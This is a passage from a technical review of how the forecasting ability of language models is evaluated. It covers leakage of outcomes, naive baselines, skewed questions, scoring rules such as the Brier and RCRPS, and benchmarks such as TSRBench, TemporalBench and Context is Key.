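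Measuring leakage requires some outside reference. If the cutoff date is reliable, evaluators can look for a sudden jump in error at that date, since a model's memory of outcomes should stop abruptly there, while its legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. They can also compare the model with a clean model, one that can't have seen any of the outcomes. For example, if the first model's Brier score is 0.05 worse after the cutoff than before it, and the clean model's is 0.03 worse over the same period, the estimated leakage is 0.02. A measured pre-cutoff score of 0.15 then becomes an adjusted score of 0.17.

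The comparison only works if the knowledge of both models goes out of date at the same rate. When Zhang and Stadie deliberately used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as the clean model, the leakage estimate for their main target rose to 0.055, whereas it wasn't significantly above zero with a better-matched model.

To check their methods, researchers planted leakage in one of two copies of a Qwen model. Both copies trained on 95 million tokens, including news-style documents about forecasting questions, but only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. A single document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents by 0.063. The jump at the cutoff was 0.052 for the copy with leakage and 0.012 for the other. The true average improvement was only 0.024, so a jump can be a sign of leakage but is a poor measure of its size.

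Among current models, the one clear sign of leakage was in GPT-5.5. Its error jumped by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, relative to forecasts that related models had made in real time. Comparisons of GPT-5.5 and three other leading models with clean models found no significant jumps at their own cutoffs, but these tests could have missed effects smaller than 0.05 to 0.11. This is a big gap, because an effect of 0.04 would be enough to change the ranking of many forecasters.

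### Continuing a pattern

A forecaster with no information about the future can still do well by repeating the past. Suppose electricity demand follows a fixed weekly pattern plus independent random noise with variance v. A forecast based on the exact pattern has an expected squared error of v. Repeating the value from the same hour last week also repeats last week's noise, so the expected squared error is 2v.

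An elaborate model has to estimate the pattern, and the error in its estimate adds to v. If the estimate's expected squared error is larger than v, the model does worse than repeating last week's value. This can easily happen when the record is short or the model fits noise as well as the pattern. In a random walk, repeating the last value is the best possible forecast under squared error, so reasoning can't improve on it.

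Naive baselines of this kind are hard to beat. Most of the influenza models in FluSight's 2021–22 season did worse than one. *From Newswire to Nexus* (2025) reports that most models in recent competitions to forecast political violence couldn't beat a baseline drawn from past outcomes. Two small language models trained on news reports did beat a similar baseline one month ahead, so the news contained useful information that the record of past violence lacked. A larger language model did substantially worse than the baseline.

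Language models that forecast from a prompt have also often lost to very simple methods. *Revisiting LLMs as Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasters* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared them with linear models fitted only to the numbers in the prompt. On exchange rates, GPT-4o had a mean absolute error of 0.36, against 0.23 for one of the linear models. The language models were also very sensitive to noise. Adding a little random noise to another collection of series nearly doubled a small Llama model's squared error but barely changed the linear models' error.

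Those results are for models from 2024 and earlier. In August, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) still concluded in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that nobody had established that language models extrapolate numbers better than specialised forecasters. But the best language models did better than those forecasters on a benchmark published in October, at least when the models were also given information about outside influences on the series.

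*WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks to create 37,665 forecasting tasks. In each, the model sees how a series responded to past changes in one or more influences and must forecast its response to another change. Claude Opus 4.8's error was 72.5% lower than that of a baseline that repeats the last value, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 70% lower. The best specialised models had errors 61% to 65% lower than the baseline's.

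Some of this success could come from copying. In half of the task types, the new change repeats one from the past, so a model can look up what happened last time. On these tasks, every forecasting method tested cut the baseline's error by 48% to 85%. When the change went beyond anything in the history, results ranged from a 7% increase in error to a 50% reduction. Copying the most similar past response could account for part of even that 50%, because it would usually get the direction right. Still, the large drop in performance shows that success on repeated changes is weak evidence that a model has inferred how the system behaves.

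### Removing the language model

When a language model is only one component of a forecasting system, evaluators can remove it and see whether the forecasts get worse. Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) did this in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* with three popular systems built on GPT-2 or LLaMA. They compared each system with three simpler versions, one without the language model and two with a small network in its place. They trained the small networks on the time series along with the rest of the system, with no pretraining on text. Across 13 datasets with two error measures each, one of the simpler versions had the lowest error in all 26 cases for the first system, 22 for the second and 19 for the third.

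These counts make the language models look slightly worse than they were. If all four versions of a system were equally good, one of the three simpler ones would still come first in about 19.5 of 26 cases. The result for the third system suggests that its language model neither helped nor hurt. It also added a lot of computing, since the simpler versions were up to a thousand times faster.

Later research has been more favourable. Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, argue that the earlier tests used too little data and only part of the language model. They used 8 billion observations to train systems built on the whole of GPT-2. In one design, which kept GPT-2's weights fixed, forecasts were better with GPT-2 than without it on 6 of 10 familiar datasets and 6 of 7 unseen ones. The first result is close to chance, and the second is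 more promising but comes from only seven datasets.

GPT-2 also beat a copy of itself with random weights on all 17 datasets, but the comparison was unfair because the copy's weights were fixed too, so it couldn't learn. On every dataset, the copy did worse than using no language model. A fair test has to train the replacement, as Tan and colleagues did in 2024.

Smaller studies also found benefits from pretraining on text. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (2026) reports that forecasts of chaotic systems generally got worse when a network without this pretraining replaced GPT-2. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026), a small Qwen model learned to forecast faster than an identical network that started from scratch. The researchers suggest that the pretrained model could reuse periodic structure it had learned from language. If so, the language model helps by continuing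 patterns rather than by reasoning.

A naive baseline takes almost no work to run, so evaluators have little reason to leave it out. Removing the language model takes much more, because evaluators have to train every version of the system and need access to its internal parts, which they don't have for most leading commercial models. If the language model produces the whole forecast from a prompt, removing it leaves nothing to test.

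### When most questions have the same answer

Many forecasting questions ask about dramatic events that don't happen, so a forecaster can often score well by always predicting no change. About three quarters of questions on the prediction market Polymarket resolve "No", according to Protos' *This bot only bets ‘No’ on Polymarket*.

Paleka and colleagues give an extreme example. Before a papal election with 100 candidates, an evaluator asks of each one, "Will this cardinal become pope?" Someone who knows nothing about the cardinals can give each a 1% chance. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and their Brier score is 0.0099, which looks excellent.

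A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. Their Brier score is only slightly better, at 0.0085. Their calibration is worse, because one in five of their 10% forecasts came true instead of one in ten.

Evaluators can check for this by comparing each score with that of a constant forecast at the base rate, the share of questions that resolve "yes". If the base rate is b, the constant forecast has a Brier score of b(1 − b). The informed forecaster's score is 14% lower, and that percentage is more useful than either score alone. The check requires no new forecasts, but it is imprecise when events are rare. With a base rate of 1%, an evaluator needs about 5,000 questions to observe 50 events, and fewer of those events would be independent if one surprise election settled many of the questions.

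Another solution is to leave out questions that are nearly settled. ForecastGym excludes those with a market price below 10% or above 90%. Predicting no change then scores much lower, but the test can no longer measure whether a model recognises rare events, which may be the ones people most need to know about.

The market price is a stricter baseline than the base rate, because traders already know that most things don't happen. A Polymarket bot that always bets "No" loses money even though it is usually right. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that half of the market questions on ForecastBench have prices within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the market price.

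ForecastBench gives forecasters a slightly outdated market price, and some models copy it. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, by Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, quotes the benchmark's managers as saying that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received.

ForecastBench uses a 100-point scale on which always answering 50% earns 50 points. The benchmark's own test models typically scored 51.5 when they weren't shown the market price and 68.1 when they were. Dominus calculates that submitting the price unchanged would earn 70.9. Most of these models' apparent skill therefore came from the traders. Hiding the price prevents copying but also withholds information that a real forecaster would have. Paleka and colleagues suggest measuring how much a model improves on the price instead.

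ForecastGym combines several of these checks. It uses questions that opened after the main models' release, saves the search results in advance, excludes nearly settled questions and hides the market price. Evidence improved the four main models' Brier scores from 0.258–0.300 to 0.217–0.244, while the market scored 0.176. The improvement was statistically significant for two of the four models. This improvement is much smaller than the one from leaked pages, but it is much better evidence that a model can use what it reads. Accuracy is only weak evidence of reasoning unless evaluators rule out leakage, simple patterns and skewed questions.

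## Does turning a forecast into a choice solve the problem?

Turning a forecast into a choice solves only part of the problem. It gives the test a known chance level and makes it simple to mark. But the right answer still depends on things the model can't observe, and the score no longer reflects the size of the error.

### Three ways to convert a forecast

Evaluators can show a model several future curves and ask which one is real, ask whether a series will rise or fall, or ask for the probability of a yes-or-no event. For the influenza forecast of 10 December, the questions might be:

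| Question | Score without any information | What the score ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these four curves shows the next three weeks of admissions? | 25% | How close the chosen curve was to the real one |
| Will admissions rise, fall or stay about the same? | 33% for random guessing | Whether admissions rose by 20% or tripled |
| What is the chance that admissions will pass 30,000? | Brier score of 0.25 for always answering 50% | Whether the count was 30,001 or 60,000 |

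The forecaster in the first section who predicted 20,000 admissions was 13,301 too low, but would get full marks for answering "rise", as would someone who predicted 33,000.

When the model chooses among curves, how hard the question is depends on the incorrect curves. If they are absurd, the question is easy even when the series is very unpredictable. If they differ from the real curve by only a few patients, nobody can pick the right one.

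### The best possible accuracy can be below 100%

Suppose again that the chance of an outbreak is 10% every week. A forecaster who always answers "no" is right 90% of the time, and nobody without further information can do better. The standard correction for guessing turns this into (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 80%, which would suggest a lot of knowledge even though the forecaster gives the same answer every week.

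In general, the accuracy ceiling is the average probability of the most likely answer to each question. Better information doesn't always raise it. Someone who reads the laboratory report from the earlier example can be certain the answer is "no" in the 80% of weeks without a warning, but has an even chance of being right in the other 20%. Their accuracy is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%, the same as someone who hasn't read it.

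Asking for probabilities reveals the difference. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster says p, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

When q is 10%, the expected score is 0.09 for saying 10%, 0.10 for saying 0% and 0.25 for saying 50%. Someone who reads the report and says 50% after a warning and 0% otherwise has an expected score of 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

### Murphy's split of the Brier score

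In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to divide the Brier score of a whole set of forecasts into three parts. Put the N forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. Group k has n_k forecasts with a stated probability of p_k, and the event happened in a share o_k of those cases. Across all the forecasts, the event happened in a share o. Then

Brier score = (1/N) Σ n_k(p_k − o_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k(o_k − o)² + o(1 − o)

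The first term is reliability, and lower is better. It is zero if events given a 10% probability happen 10% of the time, and likewise for every other stated probability. The second is resolution, which is large if the forecaster separates cases where the event is likely from those where it is unlikely. The last is uncertainty, which depends only on how often the event happened.

The formula comes from splitting the squared error within each group, much like the earlier split for numerical forecasts. The average squared error in group k is (p_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k). The average of o_k(1 − o_k) over all the groups equals uncertainty minus resolution.

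Here are the results for five forecasters over 100 weeks with 20 warnings and 10 outbreaks:

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 10% | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Always says 0% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Always says 50% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Says 50% after a warning, otherwise 0% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Says 90% after a warning, otherwise 0% | 0.032 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.082 |

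If the forecasters had to answer yes or no, all of them except the one who always says 50% would be right 90% of the time. The split shows that the last forecaster uses the report but trusts it too much.

Uncertainty is the same in every row because it depends on the events, not the forecaster. A Brier score of 0.09 shows no skill at predicting these outbreaks, but it would be excellent for events that happen half the time, where uncertainty is 0.25. Irreducible error can be lower than uncertainty, and is only 0.05 for someone with the laboratory report.

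The split needs many forecasts in each group. If every forecast had a different probability, each group would contain one event, and o_k would always be 0 or 1. Even random forecasts would then seem to have the highest possible resolution. Evaluators usually avoid this by grouping similar probabilities.

### Predicting a trend label

*MTBench* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) pairs 20,000 financial news articles with share prices and 2,000 temperature series with storm reports. In one task, the model is given a week of prices and must predict the next day's trend. A rise of more than 2% counts as positive, a fall of more than 2% as negative, and anything in between as neutral. A five-way version adds cut-offs at 4% in each direction. Papers such as *Multi-Modal Time Series Prediction via Mixture of Modulated Experts* (2026) and *Perceive, Solve, Reason* (2026) still use MTBench to test models.

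Under these rules, a forecast of 1.9% counts as wrong if the price rises by 2.1%, while a forecast of 2.1% counts as right if it rises by 30%. Ranking models by their labels can therefore give a different order from ranking them by the size of their errors. Given prices and news, OpenAI's o3 had a smaller average error than GPT-5.1 in both absolute and percentage terms, but GPT-5.1 got 71% of the three-way labels right and o3 got 61%.

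The 71% score is hard to judge without knowing how many of the answers were "neutral". Most shares move by less than 2% on an ordinary day, so a model might do well by always choosing that label. The articles date from 2021 to 2023, so newer models may also have been trained on some of the outcomes.

Given temperatures alone, o3 labelled 72% of past temperature trends correctly but only 41% of future ones, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69% to 23%. A model can calculate the past trend from the data, while tomorrow's weather is partly unpredictable.

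But unforeseeable weather can't explain why GPT-4o did worse than the 33% expected from random guessing. It probably favoured a label that was rarely right. The two tasks also define their labels differently. The past label comes from the slope of the daily averages over the week, the future label comes from the difference between two days, and the cut-offs are different.

Adding the storm reports raised scores on the questions about the future to 61% for o3 and 44% for GPT-4o, but the reports may have helped by leaking answers. These questions are about the day after a storm ends, and a published sample report on a tornado that ended on the evening of 18 October 2019 also describes water levels on the 19th.

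### Choosing the future curve

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TSRBench*, tested more than 30 models on 4,125 problems from 14 subject areas. The problems cover 15 tasks in four groups:

- perception, such as spotting a trend or an anomaly
- reasoning, such as working out what event caused a change
- prediction, which consists of forecasting and event prediction
- decision-making, such as choosing a treatment or a trading strategy

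GPT-5 had the highest overall accuracy, 55.6%, when it received both numbers and plots. It got 85% on recognising patterns and 93% on inferring a missing event in a basketball game, but only 38% on forecasting.

Larger models generally did better, except at prediction. The table gives the rank correlation between the open models' size and their accuracy. The correlation is 1 if every larger model beats every smaller one, and around 0 if size makes no difference.

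| Type of problem | Models given numbers | Models given plots |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Reasoning | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Decision-making | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Prediction | −0.24 | −0.26 |

The plain-language summary of *TSRBench* says "extra size brought almost no gain" on prediction. That is a fair description of the results, but they don't rule out a moderate benefit. With only about 13 models of each kind, the 95% interval for a correlation of −0.24 runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.4.

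In the forecasting problems, the model gets 35 past values of a share index and a summary of a news event, and has to pick the real continuation from a list. Yu and colleagues made the benchmark's wrong options either by altering the correct answer, for example by reversing a series, or by finding options with a clearly different meaning.

In the published forecasting example, all three wrong curves are altered copies of the real one. The real curve starts at 17,133 and falls by about 40 points. One wrong curve is the real curve backwards, and the other two are upside-down versions at different heights.

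This makes two shortcuts possible. Two of the wrong curves start 40 to 48 points below the real one, so a model might rule them out by checking which curves begin near the last known value. A model could also identify the real curve by comparing the options, because it is the only one that a single flip or reversal can turn into each of the others.

A model that rules out two curves by their starting points still has to predict whether the index will rise or fall by about 0.25% after an ordinary inflation report. Without the clue in the options, that is probably close to a coin toss. On questions like this, an honest forecaster's maximum accuracy could be closer to 50% than 100%.

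Yu and colleagues also checked whether multiple choice gives a fair picture of numerical forecasting. They asked the models to write out the future values and again compared performance with model size. For models given numbers, the correlation between size and performance was −0.55 on multiple choice and −0.61 on written values. For models given plots, both correlations were close to zero. They conclude that multiple-choice accuracy "faithfully reflects" the quality of open-ended forecasts.

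This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Two scores can have correlations of −0.55 and −0.61 with model size while their correlation with each other is anywhere from about −0.3 to almost 1. The written forecasts were also scored by their error, where lower is better, so −0.61 means that larger models forecast better unless the sign was reversed. The researchers probably did reverse it, because they call it a correlation with "performance". Correlating the two scores directly across models would be more informative.

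### When models prefer different answers

The other prediction task, event prediction, has a different problem. Scores range from 24% to 80%. In the published example, the model only has to say whether it will rain in New York in the next 24 hours. If all the questions have two options, 24% is far below chance, and a model with that score could have scored 76% by reversing every answer.

A simple explanation is that about three quarters of the questions have the same answer, perhaps "no rain", and some models nearly always choose it while others nearly always choose the opposite. GPT-5's 80% might then be only slightly better than always giving the more common answer. The scores alone can't show that the higher-scoring models are better at forecasting, though Yu and colleagues interpret the wide range as a sign that weaker models could learn from stronger ones.

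The questions come from *TimeCAP* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which reports F1 instead of accuracy. F1 is a better choice because a model that never predicts rain identifies none of the rainy days. Asking for probabilities would be better still, because Murphy's split would show whether a model can tell rainy days from dry ones.

### Good forecasts with wrong labels

Weng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *TemporalBench*, examined more directly whether good forecasting goes together with other skills. They used 191 time series from shops, hospitals, power grids and a laboratory wind tunnel, and wrote 2,775 multiple-choice questions at four levels:

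1. describing the past data, for example whether it has a trend
2. predicting the future from the past data alone
3. answering questions about the past data with the help of a text, such as whether a patient's heart rate was higher during a fever
4. predicting the future with a description of an event

At the second and fourth levels, the model also forecasts the actual values. Fixed rules determine the correct labels. For example, the correct label is "higher" if the median of the future values is more than 10% above the median of the past values.

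Weng and colleagues ran GPT-4o on its own and inside four agent frameworks, which are programs that organise a model's work into steps or divide it among several copies. They conclude that accurate numerical forecasts do not "reliably translate" into good use of context or events. The wind-tunnel results, at the second level, are the clearest example:

| Set-up | Average error of forecasts | Correct answers about the future |
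|---|---|---|
| TimeSeriesScientist | 2.44 | 3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 2.48 | 27% |
| MetaGPT | 2.62 | 59% |
| AgentScope | 2.76 | 46% |
| CAMEL | 2.99 | 66% |

The set-up with the smallest error gave the worst answers, and the one with the largest error gave the best. On the shop data, four of the set-ups had almost the same average error (0.12 to 0.13), but their accuracy on questions about the future ranged from 1% to 52%.

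The published wind-tunnel example suggests that a model can answer wrongly for a reason that has little to do with forecasting. The air pressure stays around 96,040 pascals and changes by only a few, so under the 10% rule the future is "similar" to the past, which is clear without a forecast. A model that answers "lower" because the pressure is falling slightly is wrong under the rule, though its answer is reasonable if the question doesn't mention the 10% cut-off.

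The errors in the table are also hard to compare, because each average may cover a different selection of series. Only about half of the wind-tunnel forecasts were usable, and a common problem across the benchmark was forecasts with the wrong number of values.

Weng and colleagues say they left questions with the answer "uncertain" out of the accuracy scores, which is a sensible way to deal with undetermined answers. But the scores may still include some of these questions. There were 132 shop questions about the future, and the scores for them are all multiples of 1/132, as they would be if none had been excluded. In the published shop example, the answer to two of the three questions about the future is "uncertain". If such questions were scored, a model's accuracy depends partly on how often it answers "uncertain".

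The third level provides better evidence of trouble with context. GPT-4o alone correctly answered 64% of the questions describing the past shop data, but only 3% of those that also required using a text. Unforeseeable events can't explain the drop, because both sets of questions are about the past. On the wind-tunnel data, however, accuracy rose from 13% to 35% when the questions also required a text.

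The evidence about events is weaker. In all four published examples, the event description is about the past data. For instance, one mentions periods of high discounts but not whether discounts will continue. A model may forecast just as well without such a description, so failing to improve with it isn't a sign of poor reasoning.

### Two explanations for the gap

One explanation for these results is that forecasting requires a different ability from describing data or reasoning about it. Another is that unforeseeable outcomes limit every model's score, which hides most of the differences in ability.

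The second effect can be large. Suppose a strong model finds the best available answer to 80% of four-option questions and a weak model to 40%, and both guess on the rest. If the best available answer is always right, they score 85% and 55%. If it is right only 40% of the time, they score

- strong model: 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 37%
- weak model: 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 31%

The gap shrinks from 30 points to 6. On a test with 300 questions, the weak model would outscore the stronger one about 6% of the time if their errors were independent. With a dozen models of more similar ability, the ranking would be much less reliable.

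One group of TSRBench problems seems to support this explanation. Models have to predict the future in the "inductive" problems too, although Yu and colleagues classify them as reasoning. In the published example, a model sees monthly sunspot numbers up to August 1969 and has to choose the number for February 1979 from 18, 35, 48 and 195. Sunspots peak about every 11 years, and the last peak in the data was around 1969, so the highest option, 195, is the obvious choice. Larger models given numbers did do better on these more predictable problems, with a correlation of 0.77. But the correlation was only 0.38 for models given plots, and larger models may just remember more sunspot numbers.

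Noise can't fully explain the larger models' low scores on TSRBench's forecasting problems. The small model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 51%, while GPT-5 scored 38% and a Qwen3-VL model with 235 billion parameters scored 25%. Much of the larger models' error was therefore avoidable on this test, at least for a model that used the shortcuts. Unforeseeable outcomes also pull scores towards chance rather than far below it.

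But these results don't establish that forecasting is a separate ability either. They could come from shortcuts in the options, a preference for certain answers or confusion about the labels. Scores can also be low when the data determine the answer. GPT-5 got only 34% when asked which of five trading strategies would have done best on a given price series, although a short program can calculate the answer.

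### What data would tell them apart

The easiest check needs only the answers models have already given. An evaluator can randomly split the forecasting questions in half and rank the models on each half. If the two rankings have little in common, the scores are mostly noise. If they agree, the scores reflect something stable, which could be forecasting ability or a habit such as always answering "rain".

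The agreement between halves also shows how much noise hides a relationship with other skills. If two tests have reliabilities r₁ and r₂ (the correlation between a model's scores on two equivalent versions of the test), the correlation between their scores is about

true correlation × √(r₁r₂)

With reliabilities of 0.9 for reasoning scores and 0.2 for forecasting scores, the two sets of scores would have a correlation of only 0.42 even if the underlying abilities were perfectly correlated. A correlation near zero would be weak evidence that the abilities are separate.

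A stronger test uses artificial series whose equations are known, like those of Lin and colleagues described earlier. An evaluator can then compare each answer with the best available forecast as well as with the outcome. If larger models come closer to the best forecast but don't match the outcomes more often, they are better at forecasting, but unforeseeable events keep the outcomes from showing it. If they come no closer, they are no better at forecasting these series.

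The evaluator can also reduce the randomness in the same series step by step while keeping the wording and option format the same. If larger models begin to outperform smaller ones as the future becomes more predictable, noise was probably hiding their advantage. If they still have no advantage when the past data fully determine the future, randomness can't be the reason. The evaluator would then have to check whether the models fail to find the pattern, to continue it accurately, or to match their forecast to the right option.

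## Do forecasts improve when a model is given relevant facts or made to reason?

Large language models usually forecast better when the prompt includes relevant facts, and sometimes the error falls by more than half. Making them reason before they answer has helped much less reliably.

Researchers test the effects of relevant facts and of reasoning in the same way. They keep the series and its outcome fixed, change only the facts supplied or the reasoning, and attribute any change in error to that. An unforeseeable event can favour one version by luck in a single forecast, but such luck can't explain a consistent difference over many forecasts, because both versions face the same events.

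### What a change in error means

In the earlier example, there was a 10% chance of an outbreak, with 2,500 admissions if it came and 1,000 if it didn't, so the lowest possible expected squared error was 202,500. If the forecaster learns from a reliable source whether the outbreak will come, the lowest possible error drops to zero. A forecaster who knows the size of past outbreaks, hears that another is coming and still predicts 1,150 will miss by 1,350 because they failed to use the information, not because of chance.

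The size of the improvement is a poor measure of how well a forecaster used the fact. The error that remains after the forecaster learns the fact is more informative. Forecaster A, who started at 1,150, can improve by 202,500. Forecaster B, who forgot about outbreaks and started at 1,000, can improve by 225,000. Both forecasts are then perfect, and B improves more only because B's first forecast was worse.

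Switching reasoning on or off is simpler to interpret than adding facts, because the model has the same information either way. The irreducible error is therefore equal in both versions, so the average difference in error between them is the change in avoidable error.

A test of whether relevant facts or reasoning improve a model's forecasts works only if nothing else changes. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026) compares forecasts from past values alone with forecasts that also use stated effects, but it uses a separate system prompt for each condition. Differences in the instructions could therefore account for part of any change in the forecasts.

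### Tasks that need the text

Merrill and colleagues had tried forecasting with text, but only on artificial series. Other datasets paired real series with news or reports that might not help the forecast. In *Context is Key*, Williams, Ashok and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote 71 forecasting tasks by hand, each with a text that should make a better forecast possible. The tasks draw on 2,644 real series, including electricity use, road traffic, cash withdrawals and fire-brigade call-outs, though three use simulated data.

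Some texts only explain what the numbers are. In one task, the text identifies a series as solar power, so a model can work out that production will fall to zero at night. In other tasks, the researchers changed the outcome to fit the text. One text describes a heatwave that starts at 6 p.m., lasts about three hours and raises electricity use to about five times its usual level. The researchers added this surge to the data, and the earlier values give no sign of it.

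The researchers reviewed each other's tasks and then asked 11 people whether the text would help. These people said it would in 94.7% of their ratings. GPT-4o rated every text as helpful, but it judged them while seeing the future values, which a forecaster could not see.

Williams and colleagues also labelled the abilities that each task might call for. A task can have several labels:

- deductive reasoning (39 tasks), such as inferring that solar panels produce nothing at night
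- mathematical reasoning (32), such as solving an equation
- causal reasoning (22), such as predicting what an intervention will do
- analogical reasoning (6), such as using a similar past event

They also labelled tasks that require recalling facts, finding them in the text or following direct instructions. They describe the labels as subjective, and a correct forecast doesn't prove that a model used the labelled ability.

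One of the causal tasks is about field fires in Montreal, which tend to be common when trash fires are. The mayor plans to prevent field fires by spraying piles of trash with water. The two kinds of fire may simply share a cause, such as dry weather, so the plan shouldn't lower the model's forecast of field fires much. The task tests whether the model can ignore an irrelevant part of the text.

### Giving the affected hours more weight

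If a heatwave affects three hours of a 24-hour forecast, an ordinary average gives those hours only an eighth of the weight. A model could ignore the heatwave and still score well. Williams and colleagues therefore call the affected hours the "region of interest" and give them half the weight. Their score, the region-of-interest CRPS or RCRPS, is

RCRPS = α × [½ × (average CRPS inside the region) + ½ × (average CRPS outside it) + β × penalty]

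In the 24-hour example, each affected hour counts seven times as much as any other hour. If the text concerns the whole forecast period, every step counts equally. The factor α puts series of different sizes on a common scale. Lower scores are better. The penalty applies when a forecast breaks a limit given in the text, such as a maximum value, and β is set at 10 to make the penalty large.

### Results with and without the text

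The researchers used five versions of each task, 355 versions in all, and had each model make 25 forecasts per version. Some models wrote all the future values at once, while others produced them one at a time.

| Model | Without text | With text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B, all at once | 0.473 | 0.159 | −66% |
| GPT-4o, all at once | 0.441 | 0.274 | −38% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, all at once | 0.421 | 0.290 | −31% |
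| Llama-3-70B, one at a time | 0.311 | 0.236 | −24% |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, all at once | 0.305 | 0.463 | +52% |
| Chronos-Large, a forecasting model that reads only numbers | 0.326 | – | – |

The improvement was statistically significant for each of the nine models that scored best with text, but it overstates how much the facts helped some of them. Without text, Llama-3.1-405B was much worse than Chronos-Large, so part of its 66% improvement came from a poor starting point. With text, its error was about half that of Chronos-Large, which better indicates how much the text helped.

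GPT-4o usually did very well with text, but in five of the 355 cases its forecast was wildly wrong, once after a text that used scientific notation. The researchers cap the score of such failures at 5. If every case counts equally, these five add 0.07 to an average of 0.25.

These failures may also explain why GPT-4o's error rose from 0.504 to 0.858 on tasks with causal information. Either a few huge misses or a general misunderstanding of causes could raise the average error, so the average alone doesn't show which weakness the model has.

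All the language models in the table date from 2024. *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025) gives separate results inside and outside the region of interest for some slightly newer ones. With text, the error of the small Llama 3.2 3B fell from 0.832 to 0.281 inside the region, but also from 0.769 to 0.162 outside it. Chronos-Large, without text, had an error of 0.536 inside and 0.115 outside.

The Chronos scores follow the expected pattern, with large errors only where the text matters, but the Llama scores don't. Much of Llama's gain came from correcting poor forecasts for hours that a numbers-only model could already predict well. Scoring the two periods separately shows this, whereas a single average would make the whole improvement look like an effect of the text.

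### Using a fact is easier than anticipating it

In the heatwave task, the text gives the start, the length and the size of the surge. A model only has to find the usual level and multiply it by five. That tests reading and a little arithmetic, which is much easier than predicting the surge from a weather map.

*LLM as Forecasting Planner* (2026) suggests that the explicit texts in the Context is Key benchmark suit direct forecasting by a capable language model. Working step by step, the fairly small Qwen2.5-7B had errors 13% to 20% lower there than those of two numerical forecasting models that couldn't read the text.

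For the influenza example, an evaluator could give a model any of these:

| What the model receives | What it still has to work out | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "Hospitals will admit 2,500 patients next week" | Nothing | Nothing |
| "There will be an outbreak next week" | How large outbreaks usually are | Nothing, if they are always the same size |
| A laboratory warning about a new strain | How often such warnings precede outbreaks, and how large those are | Whether this warning is one of them |
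| A search tool | All of that, and which evidence to look for | The same, or more if it misses the warning |

If an evaluator gives the model a fact that settles the outcome, luck no longer affects the score, but the model has little left to work out. A vaguer clue requires more reasoning, but an unlucky outcome can then give a good forecast a bad score.

*Dr-CiK* (2026) tests whether a system can find relevant facts as well as use them. On 225 tasks, it compares forecasts made with no text, with evidence found by an AI research agent, and with the original text. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite forecast substantially better with the original text than with none. The agent's evidence produced only part of that improvement, so a good score with supplied facts doesn't show that a system can find them itself.

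The way researchers choose the texts can also exaggerate the benefit. *Overcoming the Modality Gap in Context-Aided Forecasting* (2026) describes a dataset whose texts a language model wrote after seeing the future values. To get useful and plausible texts, the researchers then kept only those that improved the forecast of a strong model such as GPT-5.2. Such a dataset can't show how often ordinary news or reports would help, because the filter removed texts that didn't help.

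Xu and colleagues warn in their survey that test designs can overstate how much forecasts gain from text. They also conclude that language models often make too little use of it. Both can be true, because a test can exaggerate the gain even when the model leaves much of the useful information in the text unused.

### Giving the model the wrong facts

If a forecast improves with the right text, it should usually get worse with the wrong one. Williams and colleagues tried this on a task in which GPT-4o forecast unemployment in a US county with the help of figures for the whole state:

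| State figures in the prompt | RCRPS |
|---|---|
| The right state's figures, correctly labelled | 0.058 |
| The right state's figures, labelled as another state's | 0.056 |
| Another state's figures, correctly labelled | 0.197 |
| None | 0.263 |

The wrong label made no difference. Williams and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o tends to treat any information in the prompt as useful, whether or not it is relevant.

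That is plausible, but using the mislabelled figures wasn't necessarily a mistake. If the prompt included past figures for both places, a careful forecaster could have noticed that they moved together and used them despite the label. The test also had only five cases.

The researchers found clearer evidence that irrelevant facts hurt forecasts when they added figures for two unrelated states to those for the right state. All three models they examined did worse, although the prompt still contained all the information the models needed.

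A model should also ignore changes in wording that don't affect the meaning. *TSFM Meets LLM* (2026) reports that mild edits to the text changed a language model's forecast error by about 1% or less, while edits that affected the expected outcome changed it significantly. This test complements the wrong-fact test, because a model that reacted to every change in wording would also get worse when the facts were wrong.

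### Switching reasoning on and off

Haoxin Liu and B. Aditya Prakash, two of the three researchers behind TimerBed, later tested with other colleagues whether reasoning improves forecasts. *Evaluating System 1 vs. 2 Reasoning Approaches for Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced the ReC4TS benchmark, which has eight datasets on subjects such as influenza, energy, traffic and employment. The models forecast three or six months ahead, with or without related text. All the outcomes date from after October 2023, which the researchers give as the models' training cutoff.

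The starting point was a direct forecast by an ordinary language model. The researchers compared it with four alternatives:

- chain of thought, in which the model works step by step
- self-consistency, which generates several lines of reasoning and selects the most consistent result
- self-correction, in which the model revises its answer after feedback
- a reasoning model from the same company

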